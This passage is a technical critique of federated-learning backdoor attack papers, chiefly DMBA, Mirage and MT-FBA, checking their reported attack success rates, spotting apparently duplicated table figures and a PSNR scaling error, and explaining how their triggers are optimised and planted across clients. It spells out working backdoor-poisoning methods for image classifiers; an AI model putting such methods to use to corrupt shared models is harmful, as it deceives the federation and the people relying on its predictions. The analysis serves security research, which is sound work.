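All seven CIFAR-100 figures for channel masks, from the clean accuracy of 52.47% to the last ASR-30 of 19.77%, also appear in the experiment where Liu and colleagues reduced the strength of DMBA's own triggers from 100 to 80. Seven matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be chance, so one experiment's results have probably ended up in both tables. The clean accuracy is weak evidence that the figures belong to the trigger-strength experiment, where the other strengths gave 51.97% to 52.75%. The other triggers in the main comparison gave 53.74% to 56.32%.

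Two GTSRB figures also repeat CIFAR-100 values. The first backdoor's ASR is 65.72% for channel masks and 99.36% for triangles, exactly the ASR-30 figures for the same backdoors on CIFAR-100. Two matches in the same row are less likely to be a coincidence than one. Among the tests of DMBA's settings on GTSRB, one with a smaller frequency block and one with different target classes also gave the same six success rates.

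The 3.37% for DTB's first backdoor on GTSRB is odd for a different reason. Thirty rounds later, the same backdoor's success rate was 89.92%. Both figures are averages of three runs, so no run was above about 10% at the earlier point or below about 70% at the later one. The backdoor would have had to collapse and then recover in all three runs, while honest clients trained on images without the trigger.

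Backdoors do sometimes recover by themselves. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied independent attackers with different triggers and target labels. In a preliminary test with one attacker and a single scaled update, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 weakened at first, then began to recover after about 20 rounds and reached nearly 70% by round 100. On the other three datasets it faded towards zero. A rise from 3% to 90% in every run is therefore possible, but it would be unusually large and consistent, and a misprint seems at least as likely.

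### The claim that rival triggers fail

In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues report that backdoors using transparency blocks and channel masks occasionally failed. At the end of the attack, only two rival backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50%: the channel mask on CIFAR-100, at 23.65%, and the transparency block on GTSRB, at 3.37%. Both figures are doubtful. Without them, the lowest rival ASR is 81.57%, slightly above DMBA's lowest, 80.42%.

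The GTSRB average for transparency blocks depends heavily on the doubtful entry. If the first backdoor's true ASR was about 90%, the average would be about 94% instead of 65%, which is close to DMBA's 93.79%.

The evidence from 30 rounds later is better. DTB's first backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.57% to 28.08%, and its third on GTSRB fell from 91.73% to 51.18%, and none of these figures is doubtful. The table therefore supports the claim that some rival backdoors fade faster than DMBA's, but it gives little reliable evidence that the rival backdoors fail to take hold initially.

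ASR-30 slightly overstates persistence here. The 30 rounds are counted from a different starting point for each backdoor, so some of the rounds for the earlier backdoors still include malicious updates, and with replay those updates contain fresh samples of the earlier backdoors. Lian and colleagues use a stricter definition of persistence. They start counting after the last malicious update from any client and call success before that point "exposure". The attacks followed one another closely, so the difference is probably small.

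### DMBA and the triangles

The triangles had a higher success rate than DMBA in 12 of 18 comparisons, nine of which were made at the end of the attack and nine 30 rounds later. Liu and colleagues describe the triangles as matching DMBA in attack performance and base their case for DMBA on how hard its triggers are to see.

On CIFAR-100, the triangles led DMBA by almost 12 points at the end of the attack, and their lead grew to nearly 23 points over the next 30 rounds. On CIFAR-10, DMBA was about one point ahead at the end of the attack and about three points behind 30 rounds later. On GTSRB, the triangles were about one point ahead at the end of the attack, but DMBA was about two points ahead 30 rounds later.

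Gaps of one to three points are too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues also report DMBA results in their test of replay, under what should be the same settings. There the average ASR is 93.08% on CIFAR-100 and 99.28% on GTSRB, both more than five points higher than in the main table. Individual backdoors varied more. The third GTSRB backdoor, for example, has an ASR-30 of 78.07% in one table and 99.25% in the other. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, particularly if the replay test was a single run, but the tables include no measure of spread. The triangles' lead on CIFAR-100 holds despite this uncertainty, since they were more than six points ahead of even DMBA's higher figure.

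Thirty rounds after the attack, the weakest triangle backdoor also had a higher attack success rate than the weakest DMBA backdoor on all three datasets: 87.09% against 73.12% on CIFAR-10, 93.24% against 67.76% on CIFAR-100, and 84.63% against 78.07% on GTSRB.

### The claimed averages

The 2026 version reports an average ASR above 92% for DMBA, and above 83% after 30 rounds. These figures match the averages over all nine backdoors on the three datasets, which are 92.5% at the end of the attack and 83.6% later. They do not hold for every dataset, because the CIFAR-100 averages are 87.76% and 74.54%. The same calculation for the triangles gives 96.3% and 91.3%.

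The abstract of the 2024 version goes further and reports attack success above 93% for all three backdoors after 30 rounds. In the main table, only three of the nine DMBA backdoors exceed 93% at that point, one on CIFAR-10 and two on GTSRB. In the replay test, all three GTSRB backdoors do. The body of the same version gives an average of 93% at the end of the attack and 83% after 30 rounds, so the abstract may have used the end-of-attack average for the 30-round result.

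### How visible the triggers are

DMBA has a clear advantage in how hard its triggers are to see. Liu and colleagues compared each triggered image with its clean original, using two standard measures. The Structural Similarity Index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the two images, and identical images score 1. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a more noticeable difference.

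The 2024 version gives a score for each backdoor. Averaged over the three backdoors, they are:

| Trigger | SSIM: CIFAR-10 | SSIM: CIFAR-100 | SSIM: GTSRB | LPIPS: CIFAR-10 | LPIPS: CIFAR-100 | LPIPS: GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMBA | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| DTB | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.911 | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.164 |
| DCM | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.126 |
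| DLT | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.091 |

DMBA has the best score in every column. Its SSIM lead over the triangles is small because SSIM averages over the whole image, and a triangle in one corner leaves most of the image untouched, even though a person would see it immediately. Both measures also compare the image with its clean original, which someone inspecting a suspicious image would not normally have. Without the original, a faint pattern spread over the whole image is much harder to spot than a triangle.

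A third measure in the 2024 version, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), appears to contain a scaling error. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value, 255, with the average squared change per pixel value, and higher means less visible. DMBA adds 100 to each of nine frequencies. If the conversion between pixels and frequencies preserves total squared size, as the usual version does, the squared changes add up to $9\times100^2=90{,}000$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so

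$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{90{,}000/3{,}072}\approx 33.5\ \text{dB}.$$

The published figure is 81.59 dB. The difference of 48.13 dB equals $20\log_{10}255$, the error that would result from measuring the changes on a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping 255 as the maximum value. The same calculation reproduces the published figure for strength 80. If Liu and colleagues computed every trigger's PSNR this way, all the scores are too high by the same amount and DMBA still comes first. The corrected number better reflects the trigger's size, a typical change of about 9 brightness levels out of 255 in one colour channel.

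More visible triggers seem to persist better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The three DTB backdoors differ only in opacity, and on CIFAR-10 their ASR-30 was 28.08% for the faintest blocks, 74.73% for the middle ones and 92.43% for the most opaque. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 59.39%, 82.47% and 98.40%. On GTSRB, however, the most opaque blocks did worst.

When Liu and colleagues raised DMBA's strength setting from 100 to 120 on CIFAR-100, the average ASR-30 rose from 71.9% to 88.3%. SSIM fell only to 0.979, still better than the triangles' 0.973. A somewhat stronger DMBA trigger might therefore close much of the gap with the triangles and remain harder to see.

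The server never sees the training data, so an obvious trigger is no easier for it to catch during training than a faint one. Faint triggers help the attacker when a person might look at the input to the finished model or at the data on a compromised client. But they are harder to use on physical objects. Gu and colleagues could activate a backdoor by sticking a Post-it note on a real stop sign, whereas a precise change to selected frequencies normally requires access to the digital image.

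### The loss of clean accuracy

With DMBA, clean accuracy fell from 77% to 72.97% on CIFAR-10, from 72% to 53.74% on CIFAR-100, and from 99% to 97.72% on GTSRB. The 2024 version describes the effect on accuracy as minimal, with a "slight decrease" on CIFAR-100. That understates the CIFAR-100 loss, which is about 18 points, or a quarter of the clean model's accuracy. The GTSRB loss is only about 1.3 points, but the error rate there roughly doubled, from about 1% to 2.3%.

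On CIFAR-100, the transparency blocks and the triangles each caused a drop of about 16 points, so most of the damage must come from something the attacks share rather than from the channel-frequency triggers.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, with 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. They argue that the harder task strains the model's capacity and encourages overfitting, and that backdoors do more damage when each class has few examples. This would explain why CIFAR-100 is more fragile, but not what causes the damage.

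Scaled updates are a likely cause, because they carry any damage done to a malicious client's model during local training into the global model. If 100 clients share the 50,000 training images equally, each has 500, an average of 50 per class on CIFAR-10 but only five per class on CIFAR-100. With uneven data, a malicious client on CIFAR-100 would have no examples of many classes, and its local training could easily damage the model's ability to recognise them. GTSRB also has many classes, but its signs are much easier to tell apart, so the model can probably tolerate more disturbance before its predictions change.

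Other experiments fit this account. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious clients' weights by 5 or 10 lowered the model's accuracy and raised attack success only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues found the most lasting damage on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy there averaged 27.5% a hundred rounds after one attacker sent one scaled update, and 52.9% when a single attacker took part repeatedly without scaling. On CIFAR-10, the same two kinds of attack left accuracy at 78.9% and 77.2%. When eight attackers each sent one scaled update on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.5%, the same as random guessing.

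Two of Liu and colleagues' own results also suggest that scaling the updates, rather than learning the backdoors, caused much of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 52.63% with two rounds between injections and 56.83% with ten, as one would expect if honest clients repair some of the damage between attacks. When the server used a defence that limits the size of each update and adds noise, clean accuracy was 71.03%, almost the same as without an attack. That defence also weakened the backdoors, so the result does not fully separate the effects of scaling and learning the backdoors. A better test would have the same clients send equally scaled updates after training only on clean images. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the backdoors would account for little of the loss.

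### Whether a server would notice

A server that tests the global model on clean images would almost certainly notice the 18-point drop on CIFAR-100. The attack begins after the model has converged, when accuracy should be nearly flat, so a drop that large is far outside normal variation. Secure aggregation would not prevent this check, because it hides only the individual updates. The four-point loss on CIFAR-10 is less clear, and the loss of about one point on GTSRB could easily be mistaken for noise. A server with no test images of its own would have to rely on reports from clients.

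In the single-attacker tests by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy dropped sharply in the round of the scaled attack on all four datasets, then largely recovered on three of them. A server that tests only occasionally could miss such a drop. The DMBA table gives one clean accuracy figure per attack, so it does not show whether the CIFAR-100 model had recovered by the time ASR-30 was measured. Lian and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy in the same round as each persistence figure, which would show this.

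A server that notices a drop may not need to explain it. If it keeps earlier versions of the model, it can go back to one from before the drop, which would remove the backdoors along with the damage. It could do this even if, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, it will struggle to tell an attack from a temporary fluctuation once the attackers have stopped taking part.

The attacker may still have gained something by then. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count model replacement as a success if the backdoor works well for even one round, just as a security flaw is dangerous even if someone later patches it. Any device that used the model before the server restored the old version would have been exposed. But they also require the attacked model to stay accurate on its main task, and on CIFAR-100 none of the four triggers met that condition.

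## When some or all of the backdoors fail

At its standard settings, DMBA keeps three backdoors working on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues also varied the size, strength and frequency of the triggers, the number of poisoned images, the gap between attacks, and the target labels. These tests give 162 attack success rates (ASRs) at the end of an attack, counting the standard setting once per dataset. Of these, 148 are above 75%, 12 are below 25%, and two are in between, so a DMBA backdoor nearly always either works or fails outright. Nine of the 12 failures were on CIFAR-100.

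### More backdoors

The 2024 version of the paper includes a test with six malicious clients and six backdoors. The table compares the results with the main three-backdoor results.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%), 3 → 6 backdoors | Average ASR (%), 3 → 6 | Average ASR-30 (%), 3 → 6 | Lowest ASR-30 (%), 3 → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.97 → 75.73 | 95.9 → 99.6 | 86.0 → 99.7 | 73.1 → 99.0 |
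| CIFAR-100 | 53.74 → 45.66 | 87.8 → 94.9 | 74.5 → 82.1 | 67.8 → 61.3 |
| GTSRB | 97.72 → 94.30 | 93.8 → 98.0 | 90.3 → 92.5 | 78.1 → 78.6 |

The average success rate rose on every dataset, whereas one would expect it to fall if each new backdoor weakened the others. The likely reason is backdoor replay, which gives every backdoor more training as malicious clients are added. In a batch of 64 training images, each malicious client used eight images of its own backdoor and three of each of the others. Across one batch from every malicious client, each backdoor appears in 8 + 2×3 = 14 images when there are three clients and in 8 + 5×3 = 23 when there are six. Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers also strengthens a backdoor with a single target. The six-backdoor test doesn't show how well six backdoors would do on the budget used for three.

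The attack reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 72% without an attack to 45.66%, and on GTSRB the error rate rose from about 1% to 5.7%. CIFAR-10 is the exception, since accuracy was higher with six backdoors than with three.

The 2026 version extends the series to 18 malicious clients but does not name the dataset. If the clients kept the same numbers of poisoned and replayed images, each added backdoor would have replaced three clean images in every batch, so a batch would have had $59-3N$ clean images with $N$ backdoors.

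| Malicious clients | Clean images per batch of 64, if the rates stayed the same | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Average ASR near or above 90% |
| 6 | 41 | Average ASR near or above 90% |
| 9 | 32 | Average ASR near or above 90% |
| 12 | 23 | Average ASR around 80%; clean accuracy well down |
| 15 | 14 | Average ASR around 80%; clean accuracy well down |
| 18 | 5 | Attack collapses; clean accuracy almost gone |

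A shortage of clean images could explain the falling accuracy even if the model had not run out of capacity. It would not explain why the backdoors collapsed too, because a client that trains almost entirely on triggered images should learn the triggers well. The scaled updates remain a better explanation for that collapse. With three attack rounds per client, there would be 54 scaled updates instead of nine, and in one run by Lian and colleagues, a single scaled injection was enough to make the model's outputs no longer finite numbers.

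Liu and colleagues plotted only the average success rate in this series. Given how DMBA fails elsewhere, an average of 80% over 15 backdoors more likely means that about three failed than that all 15 work 80% of the time. The 2024 version also mentions that some backdoors underperform as the number of attackers grows.

### Overlapping labels and triggers

Overlapping target labels barely weakened the attack in the CIFAR-10 test by Liu and colleagues. The three backdoors scored 97.68%, 90.73% and 98.45%, an average of 95.62%, compared with 95.92% when each had its own label.

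Heavily overlapping triggers left only the first backdoor working. According to the paper's text, one backdoor failed almost completely, but the table shows two at 0%, which is consistent with the average of 31.80%.

Since the model gives each image only one label, backdoors with the same trigger can't all win, and replay doesn't change that. Suppose that all three triggers are identical and that client 1 trains on its usual eight images labelled A, with three replayed images labelled B and three labelled C. If $q_k$ is the share of these images with label $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives that label, the average cross-entropy loss is

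$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k,$$

which is smallest when $p_k=q_k$. The best the model can do is give A a probability of 8/14, or 57%, and B and C 21% each. It then outputs the most probable label, so it returns A for every triggered image. Backdoor A scores 100% and the other two score 0%, although the model has seen examples of all three. When client 2 takes its turn, its own label has the majority and the outcome flips.

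Backdoors seem able to coexist if their triggers differ in either colour channel or frequency. In another test, Liu and colleagues placed all three triggers at the same frequencies in different channels, and every backdoor scored above 76% on all three datasets. In the six-backdoor test, two triggers shared each channel but used different frequencies, and they also coexisted.

There is less support for the claim in the 2024 version that spacing the frequencies further apart reduces conflict. The standard triggers start at positions 15, 20 and 25 in the frequency grid. When they were spaced more widely, at 5, 15 and 25, one backdoor failed on CIFAR-100 (8.41%) and one on GTSRB (15.20%). The failed GTSRB trigger was at position 25 in both settings, and it scored 99.31% with the standard spacing.

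How well other kinds of trigger work also depends on which ones are combined. In vertical federated learning, Zhao and colleagues found that some triggers weakened one another mildly and others drastically. They also point out that several existing methods use one fixed trigger for every target class, so these methods can't attack several targets at once.

### Fewer poisoned images

Liu and colleagues tested five doses of poison. The table gives the ASR of backdoors 1, 2 and 3.

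| Poisoned images per batch of 64 (own + replayed) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 2 | 22.02 / 85.84 / 3.16 | 97.04 / 92.83 / 13.74 | 91.39 / 99.35 / 91.17 |
| 4 + 4 | 93.20 / 81.06 / 61.70 | 91.80 / 91.29 / 95.72 | 77.93 / 97.49 / 7.04 |
| 8 + 6 (standard) | 91.19 / 95.80 / 92.25 | 96.91 / 94.49 / 99.28 | 98.72 / 99.83 / 99.31 |
| 10 + 8 | 94.62 / 94.25 / 94.38 | 96.71 / 96.70 / 99.91 | 98.55 / 99.74 / 95.25 |
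| 12 + 10 | 96.46 / 98.12 / 96.48 | 98.69 / 95.16 / 99.18 | 99.30 / 99.95 / 100 |

On CIFAR-100, the average rose with each increase in dose, from 37.01% at the lowest to 78.7%, 93.1%, 94.4% and 97.0%. The average ASR-30 also rose at every step, from 32% to 88%. The average more than doubled at the first step, which added only replayed images, one more of each of the other two backdoors. But more poison lowered clean accuracy, from 52.63% at the standard dose to 48.31% at the highest.

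GTSRB does not follow this pattern. Its third backdoor scored 91.17% at the lowest dose, 7.04% at the next and 99.31% at the standard dose. Two extra replayed images should not destroy a backdoor that worked without them, so something other than the dose probably caused this failure.

### Smaller and weaker triggers

The standard trigger adds 100 to each frequency in a 3-by-3 block. Liu and colleagues tried smaller blocks in one experiment and different strengths in another, and we can put both on one scale. The calculation that gave about 9 brightness levels for the standard trigger works for any $k$-by-$k$ block with strength $s$. Over the 1,024 pixel values of one colour channel, the typical change is

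$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2s^2}{1{,}024}}=\frac{ks}{32}$$

brightness levels out of 255. On CIFAR-100 the results then line up as follows.

| Block and strength | Typical change (levels) | ASR of backdoors 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Average ASR (%) | Average ASR-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1, 100 | 3.1 | 3.57 / 34.49 / 2.11 | 13.4 | 0.1 |
| 2×2, 100 | 6.3 | 0.33 / 99.1 / 3.32 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| 3×3, 80 | 7.5 | 80.88 / 91.08 / 23.65 | 65.2 | 53.8 |
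| 3×3, 90 | 8.4 | 91.29 / 91.27 / 89.02 | 90.5 | 76.4 |
| 3×3, 100 (standard) | 9.4 | 91.19 / 95.80 / 92.25 | 93.1 | 71.9 |
| 3×3, 110 | 10.3 | 95.67 / 90.61 / 93.10 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| 3×3, 120 | 11.3 | 93.75 / 95.21 / 93.96 | 94.3 | 88.3 |

The doubtful figures for strength 80, which the main comparison repeats, fit this pattern well. Even without them, the backdoors begin to fail somewhere between 6 and 8 levels in both experiments. The standard trigger is only slightly above that range, which leaves little margin on CIFAR-100.

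The two smallest triggers were a single frequency and a 2-by-2 block. With the single frequency, none of the three backdoors took hold, and all had vanished 30 rounds later. With the block, one backdoor worked almost perfectly and the other two almost never worked, so the network could learn a trigger of that size but did not keep all three backdoors.

The single-frequency trigger was enough on GTSRB, where the three backdoors averaged 98.9% at the end of the attack and 94.6% after 30 rounds. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 96.1% at first but only 31.0% after 30 rounds. The backdoors may last longer on GTSRB partly because the triggers stand out more on road signs. By LPIPS, the standard triggers change GTSRB images nearly twice as much as CIFAR images. This can't explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the LPIPS scores are almost the same. A more likely cause is that CIFAR-100 has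 more classes and fewer images in each, although the two tests also used different versions of ResNet-18.

Trigger strength may also help to explain which backdoor fails. Of the twelve failures, eight were the third backdoor, in the blue channel, and four were the first, in the red. The second, in the green channel, never fell below 34%. On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS scores of the standard triggers are 0.007 for blue, 0.028 for red and 0.045 for green, so the blue trigger, which affects a trained network least, also fails most often. When the triggers overlapped heavily, which presumably reduced this difference, the first backdoor survived instead of the second. However, attack order could explain some of this pattern, and the green backdoor was the weakest in several CIFAR-10 tests where all three worked.

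### Timing and target labels

Varying the gap between attacks produced the most erratic result. On CIFAR-100, the third backdoor scored 92.25% with two rounds between attacks, 3.44% with five, 89.92% with ten and 95.32% with random gaps. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' argument for a moderate interval, since neither interference nor forgetting would destroy a backdoor only at the middle gap.

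Some of the results for five-round gaps also look unreliable, because thirty rounds after the attack the first two backdoors scored 69.07% and 87.96%, exactly as they did with two-round gaps. The third scored 7.63%. Its failure appears in both measurements, so a single misprint can't explain it.

The choice of target labels made much less difference. Liu and colleagues tried three sets of labels on each dataset. Every backdoor scored above 91% at the end of the attack, excluding one GTSRB result that repeats another experiment. The labels may still affect clean accuracy, which ranged from 68.78% to 73.30% on CIFAR-10. With random labels in place of some or all of the fixed ones, the backdoors averaged 89% to 94% on the same dataset.

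### Variation between runs

Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but they measured the standard setting more than once, in the main comparison and in the test of replay. In a further test, they drew the replayed samples from a shared pool instead of supplying them directly, and judged the performance comparable. The table shows the ASR-30 of the three backdoors each time.

| Dataset | Main comparison (%) | Replay test (%) | Shared pool (%) |
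|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.12 / 88.84 / 95.99 | 78.42 / 89.34 / 97.01 | 91.81 / 95.20 / 69.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.40 / 84.45 / 67.76 | 69.07 / 87.96 / 58.71 | 83.07 / 69.90 / 80.78 |
| GTSRB | 93.14 / 99.67 / 78.07 | 96.79 / 99.67 / 99.25 | 81.48 / 99.82 / 92.34 |

Individual backdoors differ by as much as 28 points, and the weakest backdoor on CIFAR-10 changes from the first to the third. The average over three backdoors varies less, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 8 on GTSRB. If the two ways of supplying samples are equivalent, chance alone can explain differences smaller than these.

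An outright failure such as the 3.44% is harder to judge without knowing the number of runs. If the 3.44% is an average of three runs, like the figures in the main comparison, no run can have exceeded about 10%, and the backdoor failed every time. If it comes from one run, it could be bad luck. The figures seem more likely to come from single runs, or from three almost identical runs. If the runs were independent and a backdoor worked in only one or two of the three, its average would be near 33% or 67%, and only two of the 162 figures are anywhere near those values.

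Standard deviations alone would not be enough. Lian and colleagues repeated their single-target attacks with five random seeds and found that split-trigger attacks often either take hold or fail. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the split trigger averaged a success rate of 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points. Two runs at 90% and three at 0% would give almost exactly those numbers, with no run near 36%. They therefore recommend reporting the result of every seed. Small differences also need more than three runs. If one setting does better with all three seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25, and even five out of five gives only 0.0625.

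Without such data, the most trustworthy results are those that hold across several neighbouring settings. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell with each reduction in trigger strength or dose, so DMBA very probably needs a minimum trigger strength and a minimum dose on that dataset. The failure with heavily overlapping triggers was seen in only one test, but it is expected from the loss function. The failures at a five-round gap, at the wider frequency spacing and at the second-lowest dose on GTSRB are isolated, so none supports a general rule about gap, spacing or dose. They suggest that a DMBA backdoor can fail unpredictably at settings close to ones that work.

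## Other methods for planting several targets

Four other published methods plant backdoors with several target labels in a federated model: Mirage, MT-FBA, MulDoor and Dual Model Replacement. Of these, only Mirage clearly gives each malicious client a different backdoor, as DMBA does. It is also the only one designed for attackers who do not cooperate.

### Rival attackers before Mirage

Nguyen and colleagues had already tested up to eight independent attackers on one model. In one test, the attackers acted ten rounds apart, and each sent a single update scaled by 100. Every backdoor worked almost perfectly in the round it was planted, but its success rate fell nearly to zero before the next attacker acted. The next attacker can't have caused that drop, so the test provides little evidence about interference between backdoors.

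Thirty rounds after the last attack, every backdoor on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had a success rate below 8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last attacker's backdoor had a success rate of 99.30% and the other seven had 0%, but clean accuracy had fallen to the level of random guessing. A model that gave every image the same label would produce all three Tiny-ImageNet results, so the 99.30% probably reflects a ruined model rather than a working backdoor.

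The triggers were also very similar. All eight were 24-pixel rectangles in the top left corner of the image, with shapes from 1 by 24 to 24 by 1. The 3-by-8 and 4-by-6 rectangles, for example, share 18 of their 24 pixels.

### Why rivals exclude one another

According to Li and colleagues, backdoors from different attackers conflict because their triggers produce similar features inside the network and because they compete for neurons. Many attacks make a backdoor last by placing it in neurons that honest clients rarely change. Attackers who do this independently tend to pick the same neurons but need different outputs from them.

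The measurements give this second argument little support. Neurotoxin, an older attack that selects rarely updated weights, averaged 52.99% with three rivals on CIFAR-10, versus 31.88% for plain poisoning. On CIFAR-100 both averaged 32.62%. If competition for the same neurons were the main problem, Neurotoxin should do worse than plain poisoning.

In a further test by Li and colleagues, rival attackers' backdoors still conflicted when each attacker used a different method. One used plain poisoning, another used Neurotoxin and a third used a method called Chameleon.

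### How Mirage ties a trigger to its target class

Mirage tries to make the network process a triggered image as it would a clean image of the target class. Suppose that an attacker wants the label "bird". It takes the current global model, freezes the feature extractor $h$, and trains a small detector $d$ on top of it. The detector learns to tell clean bird photographs from images that carry the trigger. The attacker then adjusts the trigger $\phi$ to fool the detector, by minimising

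$$\ell_{\mathrm{det}}\big[d(h(b(x;\phi))),\,+\big],$$

where $b(x;\phi)$ is the triggered image, $+$ is the detector's label for a clean bird and $\ell_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detector's loss. The attacker repeats both steps, so the trigger has to become more bird-like as the detector improves. The detector needs little data or computing power because the federation has already trained the feature extractor.

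A triggered image that fools the detector may still sit at the edge of the bird region, and honest training can later shift that region away from it. Mirage therefore adds a second loss,

$$\cos\big[h(x),\,h(b(x;\phi))\big]+\ell\big[f(b(x;\phi)),\,\tau\big],$$

where $f$ is the global model, $\tau$ is the target label and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. Minimising the cosine moves the features of a triggered truck away from those of the same truck without the trigger. The cross-entropy term supplies the direction, towards "bird". When Li and colleagues removed this second loss, the attack became clearly weaker.

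Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to 12.5% of its local images, trains on them, and uploads the update. Mirage's published algorithm does not scale the update.

This design should reduce interference because clean images of birds and trucks already have different features. Attackers who target different classes therefore end up using different parts of the feature space, even if they don't know about each other. Honest clients help keep those parts separate because the model must distinguish the classes for its ordinary task.

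### What Mirage achieved

Li and colleagues tested one to five attackers on each dataset, all using Mirage and each with a different target. On average, the server would pick each attacker about ten times during the 100-round attack window.

| Dataset | Average ASR with 1 / 3 / 5 attackers (%) | Lowest ASR with 5 attackers (%) | Clean accuracy with 1 / 3 / 5 attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06 / 98.80 / 98.48 | 97.54 | 92.37 / 92.16 / 92.12 |
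| CIFAR-100 | 99.82 / 99.05 / 99.21 | 98.65 | 71.70 / 71.65 / 71.64 |
| GTSRB | 99.73 / 99.73 / 99.58 | 98.50 | 96.55 / 96.97 / 96.64 |

The lowest score for any attacker in the series was 97.31%, for one of four attackers on GTSRB, so none of the averages includes a failed backdoor. The averages also stayed between 98.26% and 99.73% when Li and colleagues changed how unevenly the data were spread over the clients.

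The results for three attackers on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The main comparison with other methods gives an average of 99.54%, while the series above gives 98.80% for what should be the same setting. This difference of 0.74 points is larger than Mirage's lead over A3FL, which was at most 0.38 points on any of the three datasets without a defence.

A3FL is effective when rival attackers have different targets, although the paper's abstract describes earlier attacks as ineffective in that setting. The A3FL attacker simulates the removal of its own backdoor and adjusts the trigger to survive it, which also prepares the trigger for removal by rivals. A3FL's triggers don't imitate the target class, so imitation is not the only way to let rivals coexist. Li and colleagues base their case for Mirage over A3FL on how the two perform against defences.

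Mirage's standard trigger is a pattern blended over the whole image. Li and colleagues also tried a 5-by-5 patch in the top left corner, and the three attackers averaged 95.67% on CIFAR-10, 96.06% on CIFAR-100 and 94.63% on GTSRB. All three patches were in the same place, so the model must have distinguished them by their content. The white blocks in Liu and colleagues' preliminary test interfered with each other even though they were in different positions, and their content was the same. Triggers evidently don't need separate positions if the attackers can optimise their content.

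To measure persistence, Li and colleagues continued training for 900 rounds after the attack window. Mirage and A3FL both stayed above 90%, while the other methods declined quickly. Each figure is a mean over three attackers, though, so a method could average 90% with one backdoor at 70% and the other two at 100%.

Clean accuracy barely changed as attackers were added. With five attackers instead of one, it fell by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100, and rose slightly on GTSRB. Li and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model with no attackers, so the first attacker may have caused a loss that these figures don't include. Still, there is no sign of a loss close to the 18-point drop that DMBA caused on CIFAR-100, which fits the explanation that scaled updates caused much of that drop.

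All the attackers in these tests used Mirage, so the results don't show whether a Mirage backdoor would survive against rivals using cruder methods, or whether it would destroy their backdoors. Five attackers is also well short of the 18 in the largest DMBA test.

### MT-FBA and triggers for every class

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao et al., 2025) assumes that the malicious clients cooperate fully. Its method, MT-FBA, produces a trigger for every class in the dataset, and every malicious client works on all the triggers. There are ten triggers for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Mini-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

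The malicious clients behave honestly until the global model is close to convergence. Each then uses its own clean images to train a set of triggers. For class $l$, client $p$ adds a trigger $\delta_{l,p}$ to images already in that class and adjusts it to make the model more confident in the label. On CIFAR-10, the trigger may change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. After enough training, it contains features that the model associates with the class. For example, the CIFAR-10 trigger for "ship" looks somewhat like a ship.

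A coordinator then averages the clients' patterns, class by class:

$$\delta_l=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{m_p}{m}\,\delta_{l,p},$$

where $P$ is the number of malicious clients, $m_p$ is the number of training images that client $p$ holds and $m$ is their total. This is the rule of federated averaging, applied to triggers instead of model weights. The coordinator sends the averages back and the clients continue from there, for 40 rounds on CIFAR-10. Hao and colleagues call this feature aggregation. It lets each trigger draw on the data of all the malicious clients without any of them sharing their images.

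To plant the backdoors, the malicious clients add the ship trigger to pictures of ships, the truck trigger to pictures of trucks, and so on, without changing any labels. At test time, the attacker adds the ship trigger to pictures of other things to make the model classify them as ships. Because the training labels are all correct, the malicious training conflicts less with the honest clients' training than ordinary poisoning does.

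On CIFAR-10, the ten backdoors had an average success rate of 88.83%, ranging from 79.12% for "dog" to 95.26% for "truck". Clean accuracy was 89.87%, compared with 90.58% without an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that current methods in vertical federated learning have no mechanism for balancing strength between targets, and MT-FBA's procedure doesn't include one either.

With unevenly distributed data, the average rose to 93.69%, though clean accuracy fell to 86.70%. The choice of network made a bigger difference, with an average of 90.35% on ResNet-50 but 60.82% on Inception-v3. On MNIST, the triggers for some digits did much worse than those for others. Hao and colleagues suggest that simple shapes such as 1 and 7 have too few features for a trigger to imitate.

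These results required 30 malicious clients out of 100. These clients poisoned training from about round 200 until it ended at round 500, so the tests don't show how long the backdoors would last once the attackers stopped. Hao and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-100 or GTSRB.

### The "zero-shot" attack

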